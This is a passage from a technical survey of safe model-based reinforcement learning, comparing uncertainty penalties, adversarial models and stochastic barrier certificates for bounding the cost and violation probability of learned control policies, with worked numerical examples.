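In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinated inputs are impractical when the state has many dimensions, because each dimension adds an input for the planner to choose. For HalfCheetah, the number of inputs would rise from 6 to 23. They add the uncertainty term as a bonus for exploring instead of subtracting it as a penalty. A remote-controlled car trained this way learned a parking manoeuvre in 20 attempts.

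For safety, the penalised cost is useful if it is at least as large as the pessimistic cost-value. This depends on $\lambda$.

### The difference in value, one step at a time

Take any function $f$ in the plausible-model set, and write $f(x)$ and $\mu(x)$ for the two predictions when the policy chooses the action. Let $V_f$ and $V_\mu$ be the policy's expected costs under these dynamics. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

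$$V_f(x)-V_\mu(x) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_f(f(x)+\omega)] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\mu(\mu(x)+\omega)] .$$

Adding and subtracting $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_f(\mu(x)+\omega)]$ splits the right-hand side in two:

$$V_f(x)-V_\mu(x) = \gamma D_f(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_f(x')-V_\mu(x')], \qquad D_f(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[V_f(f(x)+\omega)-V_f(\mu(x)+\omega)\big].$$

Here $x'$ is the next state under the average model. $D_f(x)$ is the extra cost of using $f$ instead of $\mu$ for a single transition, when $f$ governs all the later ones. The final term is the original difference one step later, so we can substitute the equation into itself again and again:

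$$V_f(x)-V_\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k+1}D_f(x_k)\Big].$$

The states in this sum come from the average model, so simulating that model is enough. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar result using hypothetical runs that follow one model for the first $j$ steps and the other model afterwards. Two such runs with consecutive values of $j$ differ in only one transition.

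If $\gamma D_f(x) \le \lambda\|\sigma(x,\pi(x))\|$ at every state, then $V_f \le V^\lambda_\pi$. When the condition holds for the worst $f$ in the set, the penalised cost is an upper bound on the pessimistic cost-value. Errors still compound, but $D_f$ now accounts for this because it includes every later consequence of one displaced step. To bound $D_f$, we need to know how much a small displacement can change the future cost.

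### Smoothness of the value, or overlap of the noise

One way is to assume that the value function is smooth. Suppose $V_f$ changes by at most $L_V$ per unit of distance between states. The error band keeps $f(x)$ within $\beta\|\sigma\|$ of $\mu(x)$, so $D_f$ is at most $L_V\beta\|\sigma\|$, and the penalty is large enough with

$$\lambda = \gamma\,\beta\,L_V .$$

If the cost has slope at most $L_c$, one step under the policy multiplies distances by at most $L$, and $\gamma L<1$, then $L_V$ is at most $L_c/(1-\gamma L)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is $100L_c$ for $L=1$, but it does not apply for $L=1.02$ because $\gamma L$ exceeds 1.

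The value function may also have jumps, for example where a slightly different position means hitting a barrier. Noise can then take the place of smoothness. Suppose two models predict positions 1 centimetre apart, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres moves the car afterwards. The two distributions of the next position overlap by 96 per cent. The expected values of any function between 0 and $V_{\max}$ can therefore differ by at most 4 per cent of $V_{\max}$, however steep the function is. In general, for predictions a distance $s$ apart and noise of standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the difference is at most $V_{\max}\,s/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_w)$, which gives

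$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma\,\beta\,V_{\max}}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_w}, \qquad V_{\max}=\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This multiplier is finite for unstable systems too, but halving the noise doubles $\lambda$, so a more predictable system oddly gets a looser bound. It also requires noise in every dimension, but a car's position has hardly any noise of its own, since it changes by the car's speed times the length of the time step.

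In the earlier example of the car beside a barrier, an untrained adversary gave a worst-case cost of 0 when the true value was 1. The noise-overlap penalty avoids that mistake but is too large to be useful. With noise of 1 centimetre and a band of 2 centimetres, the penalty is 0.68 per step, or 34 over the 50 steps, although the cost of a run cannot exceed 1.

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) covers both cases with a single lemma. The lemma uses a class of functions that contains the value function, up to a scale factor. The error in the cost then depends on how much the expected value of any function in the class can differ between the two models. Limiting the functions' slope gives the smoothness multiplier, while limiting their size gives a measure of overlap between the two predicted distributions, which need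 not be normal.

### When the penalty matches the worst case

In the one-dimensional example with the constant band, the worst-case cost rises by 1.82 for each unit of distance from zero. The smoothness penalty is therefore $0.9\times1.82\times0.1 = 0.164$ per step, which adds up to 1.64 after discounting. The average model's cost from $x=1$ was 1.82, so the penalised cost is 3.45, the same as the pessimistic cost-value. The match is exact because the adversary always makes the largest push it can in the direction that raises the cost, and the slope is the same at every state it reaches.

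The penalty has to use the slope of the worst-case value function. With the proportional band of $0.1|x|$, the slope under the average model is still 1.82, which gives a penalised cost of 2.12, below the true worst case of 2.17. The worst-case value function has slope 2.17, and using it makes the penalised cost exact again.

An engineer would rarely know this slope, and one who knew only that the system never increases distances would have to assume a slope of 10. With the constant band, the penalty would then be 9 and the penalised cost would be 10.8, more than five times the true cost of 1.98.

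One can compute $V^\lambda_\pi$ for some $\lambda$ and then check whether $\lambda$ is at least $\gamma\beta$ times the steepest slope of $V^\lambda_\pi$. If it is, $V^\lambda_\pi$ satisfies the inequality that certified a trained value function in the previous section, so it is a valid bound. Raising $\lambda$ can make $V^\lambda_\pi$ steeper wherever the uncertainty varies, so there may be no $\lambda$ that passes. For a neural network, one also needs a proven limit on the slope, and such limits tend to be loose.

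The penalty also ignores the direction of the uncertainty. Suppose we add a second state variable to the example that has no effect on the cost but is ten times as uncertain as the first. The adversary's worst case stays at 3.45, but the penalty rises from 1.64 to 16.4. A separate multiplier for each dimension would fix this case if we knew which dimensions affected the cost.

### The multiplier that SOOPER's proof needs

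SOOPER, the safe-exploration algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, uses a penalised cost to decide when a backup policy must take over. The January 2026 paper proves that the penalised cost bounds the pessimistic cost-value when the multiplier is

$$\lambda = \bar C\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\frac{(1+\sqrt d)\,\beta}{\sigma_w}.$$

$\bar C$ is the highest possible cost per step or the upper limit on the kernel, whichever is larger. The proof follows the noise-overlap argument. Take $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $d=4$, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$. Then

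$$\lambda = 99\times\frac{3\times2}{0.1} = 5{,}940 .$$

The total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 under any dynamics, but a single step with $\|\sigma\|=0.02$ adds 119 to the penalised cost. The penalties over a whole run stay below 100 only if $\|\sigma\|$ averages less than 0.00017, about 600 times smaller than the noise. A Gaussian process whose regularisation constant equals the noise variance needs about 1.4 million readings at a single input to reach this level there.

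Some of the excess is easy to remove. The error band keeps $f(x)$ within $\beta\|\sigma\|$ of the average prediction, so this bound doesn't need the factor $1+\sqrt d$. Using the exact overlap formula saves another factor of 2.5, and the multiplier falls to 790. Most of what remains comes from assuming that every displaced step could lead to the highest possible future cost. That assumption adds one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and summing the penalties over the run adds another.

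This is still far better than the bound Rothfuss and colleagues proved for HAMBO, which grows exponentially with the horizon. Over a finite horizon of $T$ steps, Sukhija and colleagues prove a version with $T$ in place of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. For one state dimension, $\beta=2$, rewards of at most 1 and noise of 0.1, the gap after 100 steps is at most 400,000 times the average uncertainty. The corresponding figure for HAMBO, in the mild case above, was $1.7\times10^{42}$.

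SOOPER's experiments treated $\lambda$ as a scale to be tuned rather than fixing it at the proven multiplier, and the appendix gives no value for it. On a Cartpole task, the appendix plots results for several values of $\lambda$, labelled only as increasing. Larger values kept the cost within the budget more consistently but gave lower returns. The appendix does report weights of 0, 10 and 50 for the exploration bonus. If rewards and costs have the same range, the theory gives that bonus a component six times as large as the safety multiplier, or about 36,000 for the numbers above. Cartpole's own constants would change this figure, but the practical weights were probably far below the theoretical ones.

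With a tuned $\lambda$, the theorem no longer shows that the penalised cost is a bound. It may still be one, because the proven multiplier is sufficient but not necessary. The other half of the safety proof, the argument for handing over to the backup policy, still works with any valid upper bound on that policy's cost. However, there is no proof that the tuned estimate is such a bound. Wendl and colleagues instead report experiments in which the costs stayed within the budget throughout learning.

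Those experiments also learned the cost function from data. The paper extends the proof to this case by using the highest cost within the error bound at each step. For example, if the model predicts a cost of 0.3 with an error of at most 0.1, the calculation uses 0.4 and then adds the penalty for uncertain dynamics.

### Adjusting the penalty from observed costs

If the multiplier has to be tuned, an algorithm can do the tuning. CAP, the method of Ma and colleagues, replaces $\lambda$ with a number $\kappa$ that it updates after each real episode:

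$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \kappa+\alpha\,(\hat C-\xi)\},$$

where $\hat C$ is the cost observed in that episode, $\xi$ is the safety budget and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. An episode that costs more than the budget makes the next policy more cautious, and a cheaper one makes it less so. With a budget of 152, an observed cost of 200 and $\alpha=0.01$, $\kappa$ rises by 0.48.

Adding up the updates shows what the rule guarantees. After $T$ episodes, the average observed cost satisfies

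$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat C_t \;\le\; \xi+\frac{\kappa_T-\kappa_0}{\alpha T}.$$

As long as $\kappa$ does not keep growing, the average cost ends up at or below the budget. This guarantee needs no calibrated model, an advantage over everything discussed so far. However, it covers only the average over training, so individual episodes can exceed the budget. The real system also has to exceed the budget before the rule corrects a penalty that is too small. That is acceptable when the violation is a robot sometimes running too fast, but much less so when it is a car hitting a pedestrian.

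CAP also comes with a theorem for problems with finitely many states and actions. It promises that every policy tried during training is safe with high probability, provided the penalty is large enough. For a single training iteration, the uncertainty term is

$$u(x,u') = \sqrt{\frac{S}{8\,n(x,u')}\,\ln\frac{4SA}{\delta}},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $n(x,u')$ counts how often the data contain action $u'$ in state $x$. Ma and colleagues tested CAP on random 8-by-8 grids, with 500 new transitions in each of 30 rounds. If there are four actions, each state-action pair gets about 59 visits by the end. At $\delta=0.05$, $u$ is then still about 1.2, and the theorem multiplies it by a limit on the total cost of a run. The penalty at each step would be about as large as the highest possible cost of the entire run.

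Ma and colleagues call the theoretical penalty too conservative and note that there may be no policy that satisfies it. CAP therefore uses $\kappa/\sqrt n$ in practice. With this penalty, it never violated the constraint in 100 random grids and came close to the best possible return. Versions with $\kappa$ fixed at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 had more violations and lower returns. Ma and colleagues take the absence of violations as validation of the theorem, but the theorem does not cover the $\kappa/\sqrt n$ penalty used in these experiments.

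Two harder tests used neural networks. In one, HalfCheetah had to keep its speed down. In the other, a car had to drive round a track without skidding, using only images as input. The two baselines in the table, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, learn without a model.

| Task and method | Real steps | Final return | Final cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (limit 152), CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 of 100 |
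| HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 1,437 | 151 | 108 of 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah, FOCOPS | 1 million | 1,591 | 160 | 203 of 1,000 |
| Car racing (limit 0), CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 of 200 |
| Car racing, PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | −3.2 | 0 | 101 of 1,000 |
| Car racing, FOCOPS | 1 million | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 of 1,000 |

On HalfCheetah, CAP needed a tenth of the data and almost never exceeded the cost limit. On the racing task, it exceeded the limit in nearly half of its training episodes. A limit of zero is a problem for this rule because an episode's cost can never fall below zero, so $\kappa$ can never decrease.

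Fixed values of $\kappa$ again did worse. At 0 or 0.1, the policies often exceeded the cost limit on both tasks, and at 10 they barely learned the task. A value that works for one system may fail on another, which is a reason to distrust a tuned multiplier on any system where it has not been checked.

### Penalties and adversaries in offline learning

The penalty became popular through offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy from recorded data without further trials. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from the reward. It proves that the resulting policy does about as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. This guarantee requires the uncertainty estimate to be an upper bound on the model's error.

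In practice, the estimate comes from an ensemble of networks. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original work tried only the largest noise level that any network predicted, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty rather than the model's error. CAP used the same estimate on HalfCheetah. Later versions of the method tried other measures, including the disagreement between networks.

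*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. A detector labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. A simulated run that reaches an unknown pair stops there and receives the lowest possible reward at every later step. For a safety cost, the equivalent is to assign the highest possible cost to every step from then on. The resulting total can never exceed the worst possible total, whereas a penalty with a multiplier of 5,940 easily exceeds it.

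If rewards lie between $-1$ and 1 and the starting states are known, the return in this pessimistic model overstates the real one by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\alpha$ now stands for the largest error in the predicted probabilities over the known region. At $\gamma=0.99$, keeping the overstatement below 1 requires an error of at most 0.00005. The cut-off can also make the estimate too low, by up to $2\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ if the real policy enters unknown territory after $k$ steps. This is 27 for $k=200$ but only 1.3 for $k=500$, so a late excursion hardly matters.

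The theorem assumes that the model is accurate wherever the detector reports "known". The practical detector checks whether the largest disagreement between any two networks exceeds a tuned threshold, so it has the same weakness as a tuned multiplier. Kidambi and colleagues reported the best results at the time on 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. Like other benchmark returns, these figures do not test the bound.

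*RAMBO-RL* (2022) went back to using an adversary, training the learned model to produce transitions that lower the policy's value. It also reported leading results on standard benchmarks.

Researchers continued to use both approaches in 2025 and 2026. The adversarial data augmentation and value-aware model learning described in the previous section follow RAMBO's approach. Wendl and colleagues instead penalised uncertainty. They trained their offline starting policies with MOPO, penalising both reward and cost, and their simulator-trained policies with SPiDR, a 2025 method that raises the cost wherever randomised versions of the simulator disagree. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the data contain it.

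No study from these two years seems to have directly tested which approach more reliably gives a figure above the true cost.

An engineer can use both approaches to evaluate a fixed policy, since a trained adversary underestimates the pessimistic cost-value and a penalty with a proven multiplier overestimates it. In the one-dimensional example, an adversary at half strength finds a cost of 2.64 and the exact penalty gives 3.45. An engineer with a budget of 4 could accept the policy without training the adversary further, and one with a budget of 2.5 could reject it.

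## From a bound on cost to a probability of staying safe

A valid bound on expected cost does not determine the probability of an accident. Suppose the cost is 1 for each step the car spends off the road. Ignoring the discount, an expected cost of 0.1 could mean that the car leaves the road for a single step in one run in ten, or for a hundred steps in one run in a thousand. A designer who wants the car to stay on the road throughout would much prefer the second case.

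Curi and colleagues therefore define safety as a probability. They divide the states into a safe set $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$ and an unsafe remainder, and call a policy *K-step $\delta$-safe* from the state $x$ if

$$\mathbb{P}\big(x_k \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}} \ \text{for all } k=0,\dots,K \,\big|\, x_0=x\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

This covers the whole run, which is stricter than requiring a safe state with probability $1-\delta$ at each step. A car that is on the road with probability 99 per cent at each of 100 steps could leave it in only 1 per cent of runs, if it is off the road at every step of those runs, or it could leave the road for one step in every run.

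### Why the horizon has to be finite

The definition needs a finite $K$ because normally distributed noise has no largest value. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example in which the controller can put the state anywhere, but noise with standard deviation 1 then displaces it. The safe set is $|x|<1$. Even under the best policy, which aims for zero, the state lands outside with probability 32 per cent at every step, so about 2 per cent of runs are still safe after 10 steps.

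Smaller noise only postpones the exit. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the boundary is five standard deviations away and the risk per step is about 6 in 10 million. At ten steps per second, the probability of an exit within a day is 39 per cent.

A guarantee for all time is possible if the safe set contains an absorbing set, which is a region that the state cannot leave. A theorem in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) states that, for a closed and bounded safe set, the probability of staying inside forever is zero from every starting state if and only if the safe set contains no absorbing set. This can fail for unbounded safe sets. For example, a car that drives steadily away from a cliff may have good odds of never going over it, even with normally distributed noise.

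*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies systems whose noise stays within known limits and can come arbitrarily close to any value inside them. It proves that such a system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state exactly when the safe set contains a *robust invariant set*, a region that no permitted noise can push the state out of.

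The main idea of the proof is to consider a state with the highest chance of staying safe forever. That chance is the average of the chances at the possible next states, and none of those can be higher, so almost all of them must equal it. The states with the highest chance therefore lead only to one another.

Wu and colleagues use this to enlarge the certified region. They compute an invariant set, then use samples of the noise to bound the probability of reaching it safely within a finite number of steps. In a six-dimensional example, the region with at least an 80 per cent chance of permanent safety was about three times as large as the invariant set, and the region with at least a 50 per cent chance was eleven times as large. They assume known dynamics, so with a learned model the error band would have to count as a further disturbance.

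### Dividing the cost by the discount

When the noise is unbounded, a cost of 1 per unsafe state and 0 per safe state still gives a simple bound over $K$ steps. A run that first becomes unsafe at step $k \le K$ pays at least $\gamma^k$, which is at least $\gamma^K$. All other runs pay at least zero. The expected cost is therefore at least $\gamma^K$ times the probability of a violation, and rearranging gives

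$$\mathbb{P}\big(x_k \text{ is unsafe for some } k\le K\big) \;\le\; \frac{V_\pi(x)}{\gamma^K} \;\le\; \frac{V^{(p)}_\pi(x)}{\gamma^K}.$$

The last step holds whenever the true dynamics are in the plausible-model set. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana et al., 2019) proves an equivalent result for known costs, namely that a policy is K-step $\delta$-safe if its discounted cost is at most $\gamma^K\delta$.

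At $\gamma=0.99$, a cost bound of 0.01 limits the probability of a violation to 2.7 per cent over 100 steps and to 20 per cent over 300. Beyond 458 steps the limit exceeds 100 per cent, so it is useless. Over 1,000 steps it is about 23,200 per cent, because discounting gives a violation near the end of that period almost no weight in the cost.

Raising $\gamma$ extends the horizon, so a 1 per cent limit over 1,000 steps requires a cost below 0.0000004 at $\gamma=0.99$ but only below 0.0037 at $\gamma=0.999$. But the pessimistic cost-value also grows with $\gamma$. In the earlier example with the constant band, it rose from 3.45 at $\gamma=0.9$ to 21.6 at $\gamma=0.99$.

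The bound is loose when violations last for many steps. A car that spends 20 steps off the road accumulates about 18 times as much cost as one that leaves it for a single step, and the formula counts the extra cost as extra probability of a violation. Ending each run at its first violation removes this slack, because the run then incurs the cost at most once.

One can drop the discount as well and simply count the remaining steps. Let $p_j(x)$ be the worst-case probability of a violation within $j$ steps. It equals 1 in every unsafe state, and $p_0$ is 0 in every safe one. For safe states and $j \ge 1$,

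$$p_j(x) = \max_{\eta\in[-1,1]^d}\mathbb{E}\big[p_{j-1}(x')\big].$$

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) shows that the version without an adversary gives the exact probability, and that the main methods for certifying stochastic systems all approximate it. The interval Markov decision processes described earlier are one such method.

When the state has many dimensions, though, the adversary is usually a trained network, which learns little from a 0-or-1 cost, as in the example of the car beside the barrier. A more gradual cost helps, but converting its expected total into a probability of staying safe requires a separate argument.

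### A certificate built from level sets

Curi and colleagues allow any bounded cost that is at least $\hat c$ in every unsafe state. The cost may be negative in safe states. In one of their experiments, the cost is a running robot's average speed minus the speed limit of 2, so $\hat c = 0$.

Because the value adds up costs over time, a state can be unsafe now and still have a low total. Write $C_{\min}$ for the lowest expected cumulative cost from any state. By the Bellman equation, an unsafe state costs at least $\hat c$ now and at least $\gamma C_{\min}$ afterwards. Lemma 3.1 of the paper therefore sets the threshold

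$$\bar\xi = \hat c + \gamma\, C_{\min},$$

and every state whose value is below $\bar\xi$ is safe. These states form a *level set* of the value function. For the 0-or-1 cost with $C_{\min}=0$, the threshold is 1. If $\hat c=0$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $C_{\min}=-50$, it is $-49.5$, so a state with a total of $-20$ is not certified even though its total is well below zero.

So far this shows only that the current state is safe. To show that later states are too, Theorem 3.1 requires a *drift condition*, which says that the value must fall on average at each step:

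$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_\pi(x')\big] \le V_\pi(x) - \alpha\big(V_\pi(x)-C_{\min}\big) \quad\text{for every safe } x .$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, so the value has to fall faster when it is further above the minimum. Similar conditions are standard in proofs that a noisy system is stable. If the condition holds and the value after the first step averages at most $\xi<\bar\xi$, then by the theorem the policy is K-step $\delta$-safe, where $\delta$ depends on $\xi$.

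To calculate $\delta$, Curi and colleagues divide the level set into nested smaller ones and bound the probability of moving between them, mainly with Markov's inequality. If the next value is never below $C_{\min}$ and averages at most $\theta_1$, it reaches $\theta_2$ with probability at most $(\theta_1-C_{\min})/(\theta_2-C_{\min})$.

For example, let $C_{\min}=0$ and $\bar\xi=1$, and suppose the value halves on average at each step. If the value is below 0.2, the next value averages less than 0.1, so it reaches 1 with probability at most 10 per cent and reaches 0.2 with probability at most 50 per cent. If the value is between 0.2 and 1, the next value reaches 1 with probability at most 50 per cent. Treating these limits as transition probabilities gives a Markov chain with three states: low, high and "has left", which the chain never exits. Starting low, the chain has left with probability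 10 per cent after one step, 35 per cent after two and 57.5 per cent after three. Using more level sets would lower these figures.

The paper's printed formula for $\delta$ is flawed because it relies on an upper limit on the probability of landing below a threshold. A bound on the average doesn't imply such a limit, because the value could drop to its minimum every time. The three-state calculation avoids this problem.

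A much simpler argument uses Ville's inequality for supermartingales. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current one. If it is never negative and starts at $v$, the probability that it ever rises above $\lambda$ is at most $v/\lambda$. Under the drift condition, $V_\pi - C_{\min}$ is a supermartingale as long as the state stays safe. In the example, the value averages at most 0.1 after the first step, so the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most 10 per cent for every $K$.

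With normally distributed noise, the state eventually leaves any bounded safe set, so a guarantee for every $K$ is impossible. The drift condition therefore cannot hold under such noise.

### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

When the dynamics are unknown, Proposition 4.1 replaces the value with the pessimistic cost-value and requires the drift condition to hold against the hallucinated disturbance:

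$$\max_{\eta\in[-1,1]^d} \mathbb{E}\big[V^{(p)}_\pi(x')\big] \le V^{(p)}_\pi(x) - \alpha\big(V^{(p)}_\pi(x)-C_{\min}\big).$$

The condition then carries over to the real system whenever $f^\star$ is in the plausible-model set. Write $\delta_f$ for the probability that the set misses $f^\star$, and $\delta_{\text{run}}$ for the probability of a violation when it does not. The combined failure probability is at most

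$$\delta_{\text{run}}+\delta_f-\delta_{\text{run}}\,\delta_f .$$

With $\delta_{\text{run}}=0.01$ and $\delta_f=0.05$, this is $1-(1-\delta_{\text{run}})(1-\delta_f)=5.95$ per cent. The two kinds of failure need not be independent, because the limit on $\delta_{\text{run}}$ holds for every dataset whose error band contains the truth.

The chance that noise causes a failure and the chance that the model is wrong add up differently over repeated runs. The noise differs from run to run, so with a 1 per cent chance of failure each time, about ten runs in a thousand would fail. The model is the same in every run, so if it is wrong, the certificate does not limit how many of the thousand fail. It may therefore be clearer to report the two probabilities separately, as *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* does by giving a safety probability together with the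 confidence that it holds.

### Where the drift condition fails

The Bellman equation says that the expected next value is $(V_\pi(x)-c(x))/\gamma$. Putting this into the drift condition and rearranging gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,V_\pi(x)+\gamma\,\alpha\big(V_\pi(x)-C_{\min}\big) \le c(x).$$

The term $(1-\gamma)V_\pi(x)$ is a weighted average of the cost per step from now on, so the condition requires the present cost to be at least as high as this average. Curi and colleagues derive the same inequality for the pessimistic value and use it to prove Proposition 4.2. A lower value makes the inequality easier to satisfy, so they argue that if any policy satisfies it, the policy with the lowest pessimistic value does too.

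The inequality also shows that the 0-or-1 cost does not work. In a safe state $c(x)=0$, so the expected next value is $V_\pi(x)/\gamma$. If there is any risk, this is higher than $V_\pi(x)$, by about 1 per cent at $\gamma=0.99$, and the condition fails. The value rises because any future accident is one step closer and so less heavily discounted, not because the car has become more dangerous. Curi and colleagues use the 0-or-1 cost to illustrate their threshold, but with that cost the theorem applies only if the risk is exactly zero.

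For other costs, the condition is hard to meet at the state of least cost, where $V_\pi(x)=C_{\min}$ and the condition becomes $\mathbb{E}[V_\pi(x')]\le C_{\min}$. Since no value is below $C_{\min}$, the next value must equal $C_{\min}$ with certainty. The condition therefore fails if noise sometimes raises the value, or if model error lets the adversary raise it.

The worked example with the constant band has model error but no noise. Its pessimistic cost-value, $1.82|x|+1.64$, is 1.64 at $x=0$, but the adversary can raise it to 1.82 by moving the state to 0.1. The condition fails whenever $|x|<0.2$. With the proportional band of $0.1|x|$, the adversary cannot move the state away from zero, the worst-case value falls by 40 per cent at every step, and the condition holds everywhere with $\alpha(v)=0.4v$.

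Curi and colleagues argue that many systems satisfy the condition, such as those that a controller can steer towards states of low immediate cost. This is plausible for a system that can come to rest in such a state, but additive noise with a fixed spread keeps pushing the system away.

### Allowing the value to rise a little

The standard repair is to let the expected value increase by a constant at each step. Choose a function $\Phi$ that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and require that in every safe state

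$$\max_{\eta\in[-1,1]^d}\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(x')\big] \le \rho\,\Phi(x)+q, \qquad 0<\rho\le1,\quad 0\le q<1 .$$

Functions of this kind are known as *stochastic barrier functions*. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, state the condition for known dynamics and trace it to Kushner's work on stochastic stability in the 1960s. For $\rho=1$, the probability of a violation within $K$ steps is at most

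$$\Phi(x_0)+qK .$$

This follows from adding $q$ to the value for each remaining step, which gives $\Phi(x_k)+q(K-k)$. At each step, the value rises by at most $q$ on average and the added term falls by $q$, so the sum is a supermartingale until the state leaves the safe set. The sum starts at $\Phi(x_0)+qK$ and is at least 1 when a violation occurs, so by Ville's inequality the probability of a violation within $K$ steps is at most $\Phi(x_0)+qK$.

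With $\Phi(x_0)=0.05$ and $q=0.005$, the limit is 55 per cent over 100 steps, and beyond 190 steps it exceeds 100 per cent. In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) object to this linear growth and prove a bound that uses $\rho<1$. Their bound can also limit the probability of overshooting the boundary by more than a chosen margin.

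When $\rho<1$ and $q\le 1-\rho$, the limit given by Santoyo and colleagues becomes

$$1-\big(1-\Phi(x_0)\big)(1-q)^K .$$

For $\rho=0.9$ and the same other numbers, this is 42 per cent over 100 steps. The improvement is modest, even though the value shrinks by a tenth at each step, because the bound must cover every system the condition permits, including one that stays at $\Phi=0$ until it jumps straight to $\Phi=1$ with probability $q$.

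Any pessimistic cost-value can serve as the barrier function after rescaling:

$$\Phi(x)=\frac{V^{(p)}_\pi(x)-C_{\min}}{\bar\xi-C_{\min}} .$$

For the 0-or-1 cost, a constant $q$ is the wrong correction because the expected value grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ per step. At $\gamma=0.99$, a value just below 1 grows by about 0.01 per step, so $q$ would have to be at least 0.01 and the guarantee would become vacuous within 100 steps.

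Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, describe a more recent type of certificate that allows growth by a factor. Applied to the 0-or-1 cost, it gives $V_\pi(x)/\gamma^K$, the same as the direct bound. They also show that the usual conditions can be relaxed in unsafe states, which gives tighter bounds.

### How loose these certificates are

Laurenti and Lahijanian compared several certificates on a simple system, in which the state moves at each step by normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1. The state starts within 0.25 of zero and must stay between $-1$ and 1 for 10 steps. The exact probability of staying safe is 98.84 per cent.

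| Certificate | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| Polynomial barrier, degree 2 | 0.1% |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 4 | 82.75% |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 16 | 83.86% |
| Neural-network barrier | 80.2% |
| Barrier equal to 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe | 0% |
| Grid with cells of width 0.1 | 75.1% |
| Grid with cells of width 0.02 | 97.5% |

The best barrier gives an upper bound of 16 per cent on the failure probability, while the true probability is about 1 per cent. Polynomials of degrees 12 and 16 give the same result, so raising the degree doesn't help. The bound is loose because a single constant $q$ has to cover the largest expected increase anywhere in the safe set, although most runs never go near the place where that increase occurs.

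The 0-or-1 barrier is the extreme case. From a state at the edge, the noise pushes the system out with probability one half, so $q=0.5$ and the limit after 10 steps is 500 per cent. The fine grid comes close to the true risk because it tracks the risk separately in each of its 100 cells. Grids become impractical in many dimensions, but Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that existing barrier methods also become much harder to compute as dimensions are added.

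Ville's inequality also loosens the bound because it ignores how much the value varies from step to step. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames replace it with Freedman's inequality, which takes the variance into account. Suppose a safety margin never exceeds 10, starts at 5, does not shrink on average, and never ends a step more than 1 below its expected value. Ville's inequality limits the probability of losing the whole margin to 50 per cent. Over 100 steps, Freedman's inequality lowers that limit to 10 per cent if the standard deviation per step is at most 0.2, and to 0.3 per cent if it is at most 0.1. However, Freedman's inequality requires a limit on how far the margin can fall below its expected value in one step, which usually rules out normally distributed noise.

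Barrier functions can also work with learned dynamics. *Data-Driven Permissible Safe Control with Barrier Certificates* (Mazouz, Skovbekk and colleagues, 2024) fits a Gaussian process, divides the states and actions into cells, and calculates ranges for the transition probabilities, as in an interval Markov decision process. The barrier takes one value per cell and must satisfy the condition with $\rho=1$ under the worst probabilities in those ranges.

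The aim is to find all the acceptable actions in each cell, rather than a single safe policy. If the barrier starts at no more than 0.02 and the designer wants 95 per cent safety over 10 steps, its expected value may rise by 0.03 in total, or 0.003 per step. Any action that raises it by at most 0.003 is therefore permissible. More data narrowed the ranges and enlarged the set of permissible actions.

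All these calculations require the noise distribution, or at least limits on it. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) extends finite-horizon certificates to cases where only independent samples of the noise are available.

### A system that never leaves the safe set

The worked example shows how much of the safe set the threshold $\bar\xi$ can exclude. The model is $x'=0.5x$ with an error band of 0.1, the cost is $|x|$, and $\gamma=0.9$. Every state with $|x|\ge2$ is now unsafe, so $\hat c=2$. From any safe state, every plausible model leads to a next state with $|x'|<1.1$, so no plausible model ever leaves the safe set and the true probability of a violation is zero.

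The lowest pessimistic cost-value is 1.64, at $x=0$, so the threshold is

$$\bar\xi = 2+0.9\times1.64 = 3.47 .$$

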